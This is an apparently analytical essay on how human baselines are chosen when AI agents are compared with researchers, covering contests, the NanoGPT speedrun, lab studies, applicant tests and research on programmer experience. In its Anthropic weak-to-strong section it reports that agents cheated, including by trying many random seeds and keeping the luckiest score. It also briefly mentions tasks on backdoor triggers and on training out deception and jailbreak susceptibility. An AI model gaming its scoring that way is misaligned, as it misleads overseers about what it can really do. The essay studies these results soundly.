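Idle entries don't affect the human score if it is simply the best one. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven contests from machine learning and related conferences between 2022 and 2024, chosen because they call for new methods. Examples include predicting rainfall from satellite images and making a trained model forget part of its data. The benchmark sets the organisers' starting solution at 0 and the top human entry at 100. On rainfall, the winner improved on the starting solution by 212.0% and GPT-4o by 100.8%, so GPT-4o scored 100.8 ÷ 212.0 × 100, or 47.5.

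The best of the five models closed only 9.3% of the gap on average across the seven contests. That figure is out of date, because the models were from 2024 and early 2025 and had at most 5 hours per attempt (10 for rainfall). The question of what the top human entry represents still applies to newer results.

The winner is the strongest of everyone who entered, so the winner's strength depends on the number of entrants. If entrants were random draws from some pool of researchers, the best of 11 would on average be at the pool's 92nd percentile, and the best of 1,000 at its 99.9th. Some of a winner's lead is also luck, since the contest picks the entry that did best on one test set. Zhang and colleagues used the original test set where they could. Otherwise they made a new one and, where possible, reproduced the winning solution and scored it again. Rescoring removes the luck, so the human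 reference is probably a little too high on the contests that kept their original test set.

The winner's margin over the starting solution also determines how many points a given improvement earns. The top entry beat the starting solution by 61.9% on the forgetting task and by 621.3% on a task about finding hidden triggers in a compromised model. A model that improves on the starting solution by 10% therefore earns about 16 points on the forgetting task and 1.6 on the trigger task. The margin on the trigger task was so large partly because its starting solution was close to random guessing.

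A winning entry needs both a good idea and a working implementation. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from research papers and top contestants' reports, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5. The comparison is noisy, with eight attempts per task, but it showed no sign that the idea alone was enough. Matching a winner's score is therefore also a demanding test of engineering, and an agent that fails may still have had the right idea.

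### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the least time, using eight H100 processors. In most contests everyone starts from the same place, but here each entrant starts from the current record, so the human reference is a chain of improvements by different people. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026, during which the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

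By April 2026 there were 82 records from 38 contributors, and METR found that ten of those contributors accounted for 90% of the total speedup. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the contributors as volunteers. Teams that build AI research agents have since joined them, so the recent records are not purely human work. Four records name an AI agent alongside a human, and METR's own test agents started from code that already included some improvements made by agents.

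The two contributors METR interviewed for its cost estimate held 25 of the 82 records between them, and they worked very differently. One rarely read papers, looked for oddities in the trained model's weights, and spent about $3,000 of his own money over 18 records. The other read nearly everything on the topics he worked on and tuned his ideas on a single H100, and later with more than $3,000 of sponsored computing.

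METR's figure of about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of speed is based on the two contributors' memories and a model's guesses. The contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six of their records, for a combined 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. For the records as a whole, METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort from the code and discussions, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied the 10 hours by 1.58, giving about 16. It priced these at $150 an hour, roughly a junior AI researcher's salary, and rounded up.

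METR's estimate probably understates the time the work took. One interviewee reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors spent on the six records they discussed. His first record took about 70 hours, most of which he spent learning the code and the submission process.

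The list leaves out people who tried and never set a record. METR is somewhat reassured that the speedup is concentrated among ten people, since this suggests there is no large hidden pool of contributors. That reassurance seems weak, because someone who spent 100 hours without setting a record would not be on the list. METR does accept that leaving such people out lowers its estimate.

If human labour costs $2,500 per 1% improvement, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 is the better buy up to a budget of about $3,300. That threshold rises to $14,400 at $10,000 per 1%, a price that might suit less practised contributors, and falls to $120 at $1,000. The cost of human labour also depends on the stage of the contest. METR estimates that each 1% cost only about $200 before the 19th record, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques.

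*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns 19 of the records into separate tasks. In each, an agent gets the previous record's code, sometimes with a hint, and has to reproduce the next improvement. The agents of the time struggled even with detailed hints. Each task compares the agent with one contributor's successful idea and leaves out the failed ideas that took up most of the interviewees' time.

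### Are contest entrants a fair stand-in for researchers?

The best contest entrants can beat published results. In the genetic engineering contest, where teams had to identify which laboratory had made a piece of DNA, 75 of the 299 teams beat every earlier machine learning model. The winner beat the previous published record by more than ten percentage points. The contests in MLE-bench offered an average of about $26,000 each in prizes and let entrants work for weeks, so the winners had the incentive and the time to try hard. METR makes a similar case for the speedrun as a source of "high-effort human baselines", because people have been lowering the record for two years.

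It is less clear whether they are good at research. Contest entrants are given the problem and the measure of success, and they can make a lot of progress through careful tuning. Contributions that METR classed as shallow or moderate made up roughly 21-fold of the speedrun's 31-fold gain. One contributor got a 30% speedup by switching to a newly released software feature. But at least some contributors were plainly doing research. The speedrun produced Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights during training, which developers later used for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. About a third of the records after the first 20 introduced an original idea.

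On balance, the top scores in a contest with many entrants are a better guide to strong human performance than the best score among two or three hired people, provided the agent had similar tools to the contestants and the paper states how much time each had. Scores in the middle of a contest are a poor guide to how the typical researcher would perform. Even a small hired group is more useful for that purpose, because the evaluator can find out who its members are and what they did.

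Contests can also identify people whom recruiters would have missed. Two industry teams and a team of undergraduates took the top three places in the AssetOpsBench challenge. The undergraduates would not have qualified as baseliners for PaperBench.

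## What does a baseline drawn from a frontier lab's own staff measure?

When a company claims that AI could soon do its research, the right comparison is with the people who do that research now. Contest entrants and hired PhDs can show how skilled people handle an unfamiliar problem, but they don't know the lab's code or which ideas its researchers have tried and dropped. METR's contractors were far slower than its own maintainers at fixing the same issues, so a model that keeps up with contractors could still be far behind a lab's staff.

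Lab staff are also hard for outsiders to study. The company decides who takes part, what they work on and what to publish, and an outside evaluator can't recruit more of its researchers to repeat the work. TasteVal's former lab researchers were a partial substitute for current staff. The labs' own comparisons vary widely in whom they measured, and some do not identify any people.

### Two researchers and four existing methods

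*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) compared Anthropic's AI agents with people on weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in AI safety. A weak model labels some training data, often wrongly, and the researcher has to train a stronger model on those labels to outperform the weak one. The score is 0 if the stronger model only matches the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, compared with a human baseline of 0.23.

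Two of the project's five researchers produced that baseline. They spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels the weak model was confident about, and reported the best result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls them "two of our researchers". Neither publication identifies them, describes their experience, or gives how many hours a day they worked. They may not both have been ordinary employees, because part of the work came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers on safety projects.

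The people and the agents also had different tasks, since the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent their own. The agents received the code for the human-tuned methods at the start, so they could build on the researchers' week of work. They could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the test set work more like a practice set. Some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that happened to score best.

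The agents and the human baseline probably cost about the same. The agents used roughly $18,000 of computing and model time, which would pay for 120 hours of work at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours, though their own experiments would add to the cost.

The two baseliners had helped build the task, so they knew the datasets and scoring better than any hired baseliner could, which would normally raise their score. But they were also testing their own system, and had little reason to spend a second week improving the score it had to beat. Wen and colleagues use the low scores of the human-tuned methods, mostly around 0.2, both as the human baseline and as evidence that they had made the datasets hard.

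Even on their own problem, the researchers' expertise did not always let them predict what would happen. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and none of the researchers foresaw how the agents would cheat.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large for the choice of two people to explain. It also partly held up on new data. On mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 and 0.47, and the coding score was still double the human baseline. A related method gave no clear improvement on one of Anthropic's production models. The study is good evidence that agents can beat a week spent tuning known methods, but weak evidence of what two researchers could have invented in that week.

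Anthropic's later essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week and the agents recovered 97%. It mentions that humans chose the problem and the scoring, but omits that the two researchers only tuned existing methods. Anthropic has published the code and datasets, so outsiders could make a fairer comparison by giving a few researchers a week and the same freedom as the agents, although those researchers would not be Anthropic staff.

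### Twenty-eight researchers from outside the lab

Anthropic's next comparison, in August 2026, involved many more people, but they apparently did not work at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, testing methods and building on one another's results. Wen, who also led the April project, is listed on this paper under UC Berkeley.

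The 28 human researchers came from a pool of vetted experts at Surge AI, a company that supplies people for AI training and evaluation. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They averaged 2.5 years of safety work, less than the three years of machine learning experience that Mercor requires, though the two figures cover different kinds of work.

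Each researcher chose the problem they felt most confident about, leaving three of the ten unchosen. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method in a web form. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed the proposals, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the 30 that passed. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them.

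The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people had attempted, but the agents had many more chances. Each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people contributed 30 ideas across the seven problems, or about four per problem. If agents and people produced ideas of equal quality, the best of 154 ideas on one problem would come from the agents 150 times out of 154, or 97% of the time. The agents would then win all seven problems with a probability of (150 ÷ 154)⁷, or roughly 83%. This calculation assumes the agents' ideas are independent, although later ones build on earlier ones. Even so, winning all seven is weak evidence that a single agent's idea is better than a single researcher's.

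The scoring rule also disadvantaged anyone who could not test a method. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that greatly improved two benchmarks but slightly worsened a third scored zero. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed that check and scored above zero. An agent whose method failed in the same way could fix it and try again. The best human proposal on deception described its training settings as "starting values to tune", but its author never got to tune them.

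How Anthropic summarises the human scores matters as much as who the people were. Anthropic reports that six researchers proposed methods that closed 20% of the deception gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents' methods, and that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The best human proposal must therefore have closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on whether "20% better" means percentage points or a ratio, and whether it refers to the 85% figure or to the 82% the agents closed in the run that Anthropic plots. A reader who saw only the averages would underestimate the best researcher, who came fairly close to the agents without running any experiments.

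Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. They present it as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. They also warn that researchers at frontier labs might have more time, resources and incentive to develop strong ideas. The people in the study earned $150 an hour and the agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a company could run many agents for the price of one researcher, though each agent might be considerably worse.

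A second experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids some of these problems because agents did all the testing. They started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from the agents' own choices, and the two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that the ideas of people with a few years' experience gave the agents little they could not have found themselves, at least on problems with good benchmarks and a large published literature.

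### Anthropic's researchers at work

*When AI builds itself* includes one comparison between AI models and Anthropic's researchers doing their normal jobs. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and that of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

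The baseliners here knew the projects and tools and were doing work that mattered to them, which no hired group can offer. But Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the moments because the researchers had done badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. In this design, the choice of decisions matters more than the choice of researchers. A claim about replacing researchers needs the models' win rate on a random sample of decisions, which Anthropic does not report. The judge was also a Claude model, which may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

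### Human times without named people

Some labs compare their models with a human's time on a task without saying who was timed, or whether anyone was. With each model release, Anthropic asks Claude to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher "would need" four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

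That wording could describe several people's recorded times or one engineer's guess. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were involved, what their jobs were or whether they had seen the code before. Someone who maintains the code every day would probably need much less time than a new hire. Anthropic advises against reading much into the multiples, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It considers comparisons between models and with a skilled human more informative, but it doesn't explain the figure used for the human comparison.

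The human figure also goes no higher than fourfold. The comparison shows that Mythos Preview did far more than a person could in a working day, but not how far a person would get in a month.

OpenAI's claim about an automated research intern also relies on estimated human time. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of building one. It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher several days. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman had called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

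The definition measures tasks by a skilled researcher's time, even though the word "intern" suggests a beginner. A real intern might need two weeks for a task that takes a skilled researcher three days. A system that could reliably do such tasks would therefore be more capable than most interns at this kind of work, though it would still need someone to define the task.

OpenAI did not have interns or researchers attempt the tasks for comparison. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the work staff gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, presumably ones they expected an agent to manage. Even so, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

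OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Agents there now put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, rather than how many researchers they could replace. That seems right, since an agent can spend a workday on something a person would have finished in an hour or never have started.

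Employees' estimates of time saved may be too high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Employees may also overestimate how long a task would have taken by hand, which would make AI look more capable.

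### Job applicants

A lab's applicants are a different group from its staff and are much easier to count. Tristan Hume, who leads work on making Anthropic's models run efficiently, designed a take-home test for applicants. Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that applicants get a slow program for a simulated AI chip and must make it run in as few clock cycles as possible. More than 1,000 people have completed the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

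This group is far larger than any other in the lab comparisons, and its members had a strong reason to do well. Hume avoided a deep learning problem because most engineers with the right skills had not yet worked in that field. There is also some evidence that high scorers on the test do well on the job, which few baselines have. An early top scorer soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a model launch, and Anthropic hired several of its strongest performance engineers straight from undergraduate degrees after they did well on the test. These are examples rather than a measured correlation, and they leave out everyone Anthropic rejected.

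By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every applicant's result within the four-hour limit, so Hume made the test harder and cut the limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best two-hour score. "Claude beats applicants" would have been a fair summary at each of these points, but at first it would have meant beating typical applicants, most of whom were not hired. If the "dozens" who were hired number under 100, they were fewer than one in ten applicants, and they are a better guide to the staff.

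The applicant who did best within two hours had relied heavily on Claude 4, so Opus 4.5 matched a person working with an older Claude model. Without a time limit, people were still ahead. Hume published the following results for the original problem.

| Attempt | Time | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best applicant within the limit | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | Not stated | 1,790 |
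| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's internal test system | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same system | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved system | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Fastest human submission | Unlimited | No figure given, but substantially fewer than Claude's best |

Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so the human lead may have disappeared. But the results show that whether people or models do best depends on the time limit. Applicants typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, a disadvantage that shrinks when they have a week.

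Hume eventually replaced the test with programming puzzles that use a tiny, unusual set of instructions, because Claude had less experience with such problems. One of his most capable colleagues scored higher on the new version than any applicant so far. Although this is only one employee's result, it suggests that applicants' scores may understate what the best staff can do.

Hume regrets that the new test looks less like the job. Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, system design and checking that systems are correct, all of which are hard to test in two hours. If evaluators keep choosing problems where people still beat the models, the human scores will represent the applicants' daily work less and less.

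### Which researchers the safety thresholds describe

AI companies also compare models with researchers when deciding how much protection a model needs. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the thresholds for AI research usually refer to the company's own staff.

In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and did not cross a separate threshold for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of progress. The company's earlier standard referred to more junior people. *Claude 4*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's 2025 models, gives it as "entry-level researcher capability". According to Anthropic, new employees mostly carry out tasks that others have specified, while the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. A model could therefore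 have met the 2025 standard and still be far from replacing Anthropic's research staff as a whole.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level includes an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its automation threshold at a model that can do all the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

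These standards would need different baselines. Timing individual engineers on set tasks could help to test OpenAI's "High" level, but Google DeepMind's standard would require comparing a model with a team that also chooses its projects and drops the bad ones. Even two highly skilled people spending a week on one problem could not show whether a model meets that standard. Only the company can assemble such a team, so outsiders must rely on its judgement. A company benefits from a weak human baseline when it wants to show off its agents, and from a strong one when it wants to avoid crossing a safety threshold.

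OpenAI's 2025 wording adds another difficulty because its baseline is how the company's researchers worked in 2024. By mid-August 2026, the median person in its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI processing a day. To recreate the 2024 baseline, OpenAI would have to take those tools away from people who may be out of practice without them. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, had not personally written any code for about five months.

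## Do more years of experience give a stronger baseline?

Safety frameworks describe researchers by seniority, from entry-level to mid-career, and recruiters such as Mercor ask for a minimum number of years. Both assume that people get better at research the longer they do it. Psychologists have found that practice improves performance only under certain conditions, and machine learning research only partly meets them. In software engineering, the nearest field with direct measurements, years of experience predict performance weakly or not at all.

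### When practice makes people better

Experience clearly improves performance in chess. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein report that players need a decade of serious play to become strong. In that time they learn to recognise tens of thousands of patterns, which lets them find a good move without working through every alternative.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, by Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, summarises the work of the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who concluded that people improve when they practise with the aim of getting better, and that experience alone is not enough. Routine work did little for them, and performance sometimes fell as experience grew. Researchers had long assumed that expertise in any field came with experience, usually estimated at ten years or 10,000 hours.

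The value of experience also depends on the type of work. Larrick and Feiler argue that experience produces expertise only if people get quick, accurate feedback, which is possible only when the task is predictable. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) uses differences between tasks to explain why studies of experts disagreed. Decision researchers, who tended to find experts unreliable, had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists, who found experts impressive, had studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Experts also do better on repetitive tasks and on problems that people can break into parts.

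Feedback in machine learning research is fast for some tasks and slow for others. Someone tuning a small model gets a score within minutes or hours and can try again the same day. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and if the project fails, the researcher may not know whether the idea or the implementation was at fault.

People with the same number of years of experience may have had very different amounts of feedback on their work. An engineer who sees the results of ten small experiments every working day will see 11,500 results in five years of 230 working days each, while a colleague who finishes one large training run a month will see 60. Even frequent feedback can mislead, because results vary by chance from run to run, and a researcher who never checks how much they vary could spend years learning the wrong lessons. The field also changes quickly,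 so some of what a person learned five years ago may no longer be useful.

If this reasoning is right, experience should help most on tasks like those in the benchmarks, which have a clear score and allow many attempts, if the person has done similar work recently. It should help less with deciding what to work on.

### What studies of programmers have measured

The best-known figure on differences between programmers, 28 to 1, comes from a 1968 paper by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*. The study tested whether people debug faster at a terminal than when they hand in a program and wait two hours for the output. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs, one that worked out algebraic equations and one that found the way through a maze. The slowest took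 170 hours to debug the algebra program, and the fastest took 6.

Much of that gap came from differences in working conditions rather than ability. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the programmer who took 170 hours wrote in machine language and waited for each result, while the one who took 6 hours used a high-level language at a terminal. Sackman and colleagues counted the waiting as part of the time. Dickey points out in *Programmer variability* that only eight of the twelve already knew the high-level language.

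Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, recalculated the 28:1 ratio. Among people who worked under the same conditions, it was at most 14 to 1, and without the three who chose machine-level code it was 9.5 to 1. He also objected to comparing the best person with the worst, because a large enough group will always include someone slower. He therefore collected 1,491 work times from 614 people in other software experiments and compared the typical member of the slower half of each group with the typical member of the faster half. The slower person usually took about twice as long. The standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) was about half the average time.

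A ratio of two to one is much smaller than 28 to 1, but it is still a large difference between people an evaluator might describe in the same words. In the 1968 study, Sackman and colleagues also ran a second experiment with nine trainees, whose results varied slightly less, relative to their average, than those of the experienced programmers. They suggest this may be because the experienced group had harder problems and more varied backgrounds.

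Sackman and colleagues also gave both groups a written test of programming knowledge. Scores correlated with the trainees' class grades but not detectably with the experienced programmers' performance. They suggested that general ability matters most early in a career and that specialised skills gradually become more important. With only 21 people in total, this was a guess, but it would explain why a general screening test might work better on students than on senior staff.

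Dieste and colleagues tested whether people with more years of experience program better. They pooled ten small experiments at four companies and three universities, in which 126 students and professionals each wrote a short program, either to steer an imaginary vehicle around obstacles or to keep score in bowling. Most did not finish. The researchers ran checks on the code and measured productivity as the share of all checks that it passed. For quality, they counted only the parts of the program that the person had made some progress on.

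| Years of programming | Correlation with quality | Correlation with productivity |
|---|---|---|
| In industry | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| In academia | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Only the correlations for academic years were statistically significant. In a regression that controlled for other differences between participants, each year of programming in academia was associated with a quality score about 3.6 points higher, out of 100, and a computer science degree with a score about 19 points higher. Years in industry made no detectable difference. The 15 professionals with more than ten years' experience passed 24% of the checks on average, while the five with less than two years passed 47%, although five people are too few to prove much.

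Dieste and colleagues suggest that university study works like deliberate practice, whereas much professional programming is routine. That is plausible, but the experiment may also have favored students. Teachers often use its two exercises, and 45 of 55 students already worked in its programming environment, compared with 34 of 70 professionals, so some professionals may have lost time to unfamiliar tools. The researchers also could not assign people different amounts of experience, so the results do not show that academic years caused the better scores.

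Other studies show a stronger link between experience and performance. Dag Sjøberg and Gunnar Bergersen report a correlation of around 0.30 across their own studies, in a set of commentaries that Feldt, Zimmermann and colleagues published in *Empirical Software Engineering*. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that the more experienced of two randomly chosen programmers does better about 60% of the time. With Dieste and colleagues' correlation of 0.11 for quality, it would be about 53%. In the same commentaries, Per Runeson recalls that more experienced reviewers found fewer faults in his doctoral research on software inspections, a result he checked two or three times before he believed it.

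Sjøberg and Bergersen regard experience as a stand-in for the knowledge, skill and motivation that make people perform well, and they would rather measure skill directly. In one of their experiments, every participant changed the same small Java program before the main tasks, and the researchers used the results to adjust for differences in ability between groups.

### Students and professionals

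Evaluators of AI models often choose between PhD students and working engineers, and software engineering researchers have argued about a similar choice for decades. Most of their experiments use students, as Salman, Misirli and Juristo note in *Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?* Sjøberg and Bergersen found that only 139 of the 1,752 participants in experiments that three leading journals had recently published were professionals.

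The commentaries responded to seven researchers who had defended the use of students. The seven argued that neither students nor professionals are better in general, and that a study should describe how real, relevant and recent its participants' experience is. They had surveyed other researchers in the field, who mostly disagreed with them about the drawbacks of using professionals.

Sjøberg and Bergersen think professionals are more skilled than students on average but that the two groups overlap a great deal. Graduate students may be more skilled than junior professionals, depending on the topic. A small study that recruits whoever is available will therefore sometimes find students matching or outperforming professionals, and they warn against treating such results as proof that students are good substitutes. In Dieste and colleagues' data, professionals scored slightly higher than students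 on quality (60% against 57%) but lower on productivity (34% against 46%).

A study's conclusion about a tool can also depend on how senior its participants are. Sjøberg and Bergersen found in earlier work that programming in pairs helped junior developers but made senior ones perform worse. AI assistants, which Mercor allows baseliners to use, could likewise help second-year PhD students much more than senior researchers, or the reverse. The gap between the two groups would then depend on which tools the evaluator permits.

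Published baselines for machine learning research offer little direct evidence on whether more experience gives a stronger baseline. Kwa and colleagues report an average of about five years' experience for METR's contractors, and Chen and colleagues report 2.5 years for their 28 safety researchers, but these averages don't show whether the more experienced people scored higher. The clearest hints come from the new graduates whom Anthropic hired for their test scores and the undergraduates who did well in the AssetOpsBench challenge. Both cases show that people with little experience can do very well, but they don't show how the typical undergraduate compares with the typical senior engineer, because they cover only people who succeeded.

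### Why two or three people cannot settle it

An evaluator could try to test whether experience strengthens a baseline by comparing people with little experience to people with a lot. With only two or three people in each group, the result would depend mostly on which individuals took part.

Suppose a research task is scored from 0 to 100, and less experienced researchers average 50 while more experienced ones average 60. The standard deviation is 20 in both groups, so about two thirds of the less experienced researchers score between 30 and 70. Sjøberg and Bergersen's correlation of 0.30 would produce roughly this 10-point gap between the less experienced and more experienced halves of a workforce. The table assumes that scores in each group follow a bell curve.

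| People hired from each group | Chance that the less experienced group has the higher average | Expected best score, less experienced | Expected best score, more experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 31% | 61 | 71 |
| 3 | 27% | 67 | 77 |
| 10 | 13% | 81 | 91 |

With two people from each group, the less experienced pair would do better nearly a third of the time, even though experience helps in this example. The evaluator would need 22 people from each group to bring that chance below 5%. TasteVal had 24 people in total, spread over eight tasks.

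Prechelt found the same effect in real data. Differences between groups tended to appear larger in experiments with smaller groups, because one very fast or slow person affects a small group's average more. After he allowed for this, only half of the experiments showed a difference of more than 14% between their groups, whereas two individuals in the same group could easily differ by a factor of two.

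PaperBench and TasteVal used the best score for their human baselines, and that score also depends on the number of people. In the example, hiring a second person raises the expected best score by 11 points, while replacing one less experienced person with a more experienced one raises it by 10. Four less experienced people would produce about the same best score as two more experienced ones, roughly 71. The number of people who attempted each task is therefore at least as important to report as their seniority.

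### What a minimum number of years guarantees

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used experience as an entry requirement. It tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals built 1,320 tasks from their own work, each taking a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which.

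Everyone who wrote tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and the average was 14. Their CVs also had to show recognition, promotion and management responsibilities, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Kmart.

The four-year rule guarantees that nobody was new to the job and, together with the promotions, shows that at least one employer was satisfied with the person's work. They are much weaker evidence of how well someone does a particular task. Promotion often moves people into management, so a person with 14 years' experience may have done little hands-on work in the last five. A quiz at the end of a training course probably tests understanding of the project's instructions more than skill at the job.

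In the example above, if experience and scores have a correlation of 0.30, a minimum number of years that turns away the least experienced quarter of applicants raises the average score of the rest by about 2.5 points out of 100. A trial task whose results had twice that correlation with scores would raise it by about 5 points while rejecting the same number of people. The first estimate treats every year as equally valuable, but the early years presumably matter most, since a complete beginner could not do the task at all. A low minimum may therefore be worth having even if a higher one adds little.

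In addition to applying the entry rule, Patwardhan and colleagues had other people review every task at least three times, and five times on average. The professionals revised their tasks between rounds. These reviews could catch poor work from someone with an excellent CV.

The large number of tasks also made the baseline more reliable. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. Unusually strong and weak individuals partly cancel out over 220 tasks, so this figure is a reasonable guide to how the model compared with the group as a whole. But the subset has only five tasks for each occupation, so a claim that the model beats the professionals in a particular occupation would rest on five pieces of human work.

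Experienced judges did not always agree on what good work looks like, and professionals in the same occupation agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. Evaluators of machine learning research avoid this problem when a program computes the score, but not when people judge a research plan or a written report.

A minimum number of years makes most sense for claims about people who do a job for a living, the kind GDPval is meant to support. Years in the occupation show that a person belongs to that population, although GDPval's experts, with an average of 14 years and a history of promotions, may be more senior than the typical worker. The same rule would fit machine learning less well, because PhD students do much of the research. A four-year minimum could exclude many of them, and an evaluator would have no reason to think the remaining people were better researchers.

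## How much does it matter that the task falls in the baseliner's specialty?

A minimum number of years also doesn't account for what the person spent them on. This is a problem in machine learning, where a person can be excellent at one specialty without ever having worked in the others. Someone who trains large language models from scratch has to mix data and keep a run stable for weeks. A reinforcement learning researcher designs rewards and watches for models that exploit them. Engineers who write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, work on moving numbers through memory quickly, and data curators decide which text a model should be trained on.

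*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations in which agents reproduce published studies, enter Kaggle contests, post-train small language models or search for faster ways to train one. Evaluators test one model on all of these tasks, but hardly anyone specializes in all of them, so the human score depends on how closely a baseliner's own field fits the task.

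### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has one task in each of five specialties, and the researchers available for hire are spread evenly across the five. On the normalised scale, a person scores 1.0 on a task in their own specialty and 0.4 on any other. If the evaluator assigns people at random, one in five gets a matching task, so the average is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that scores 0.7 on every task beats that average. If the evaluator gives everyone a task in their own specialty, the human average is 1.0 and the same model loses on every task.

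A panel breaks even when half its members are matched, which gives an average of exactly 0.7. Readers therefore can't tell who won unless the paper reports how many of its baseliners were working in their own field.

Taking the best attempt on each task helps, because a larger group is more likely to include a specialist.

| People per task, assigned at random | Chance that at least one is a specialist | Average best score |
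|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.94 |

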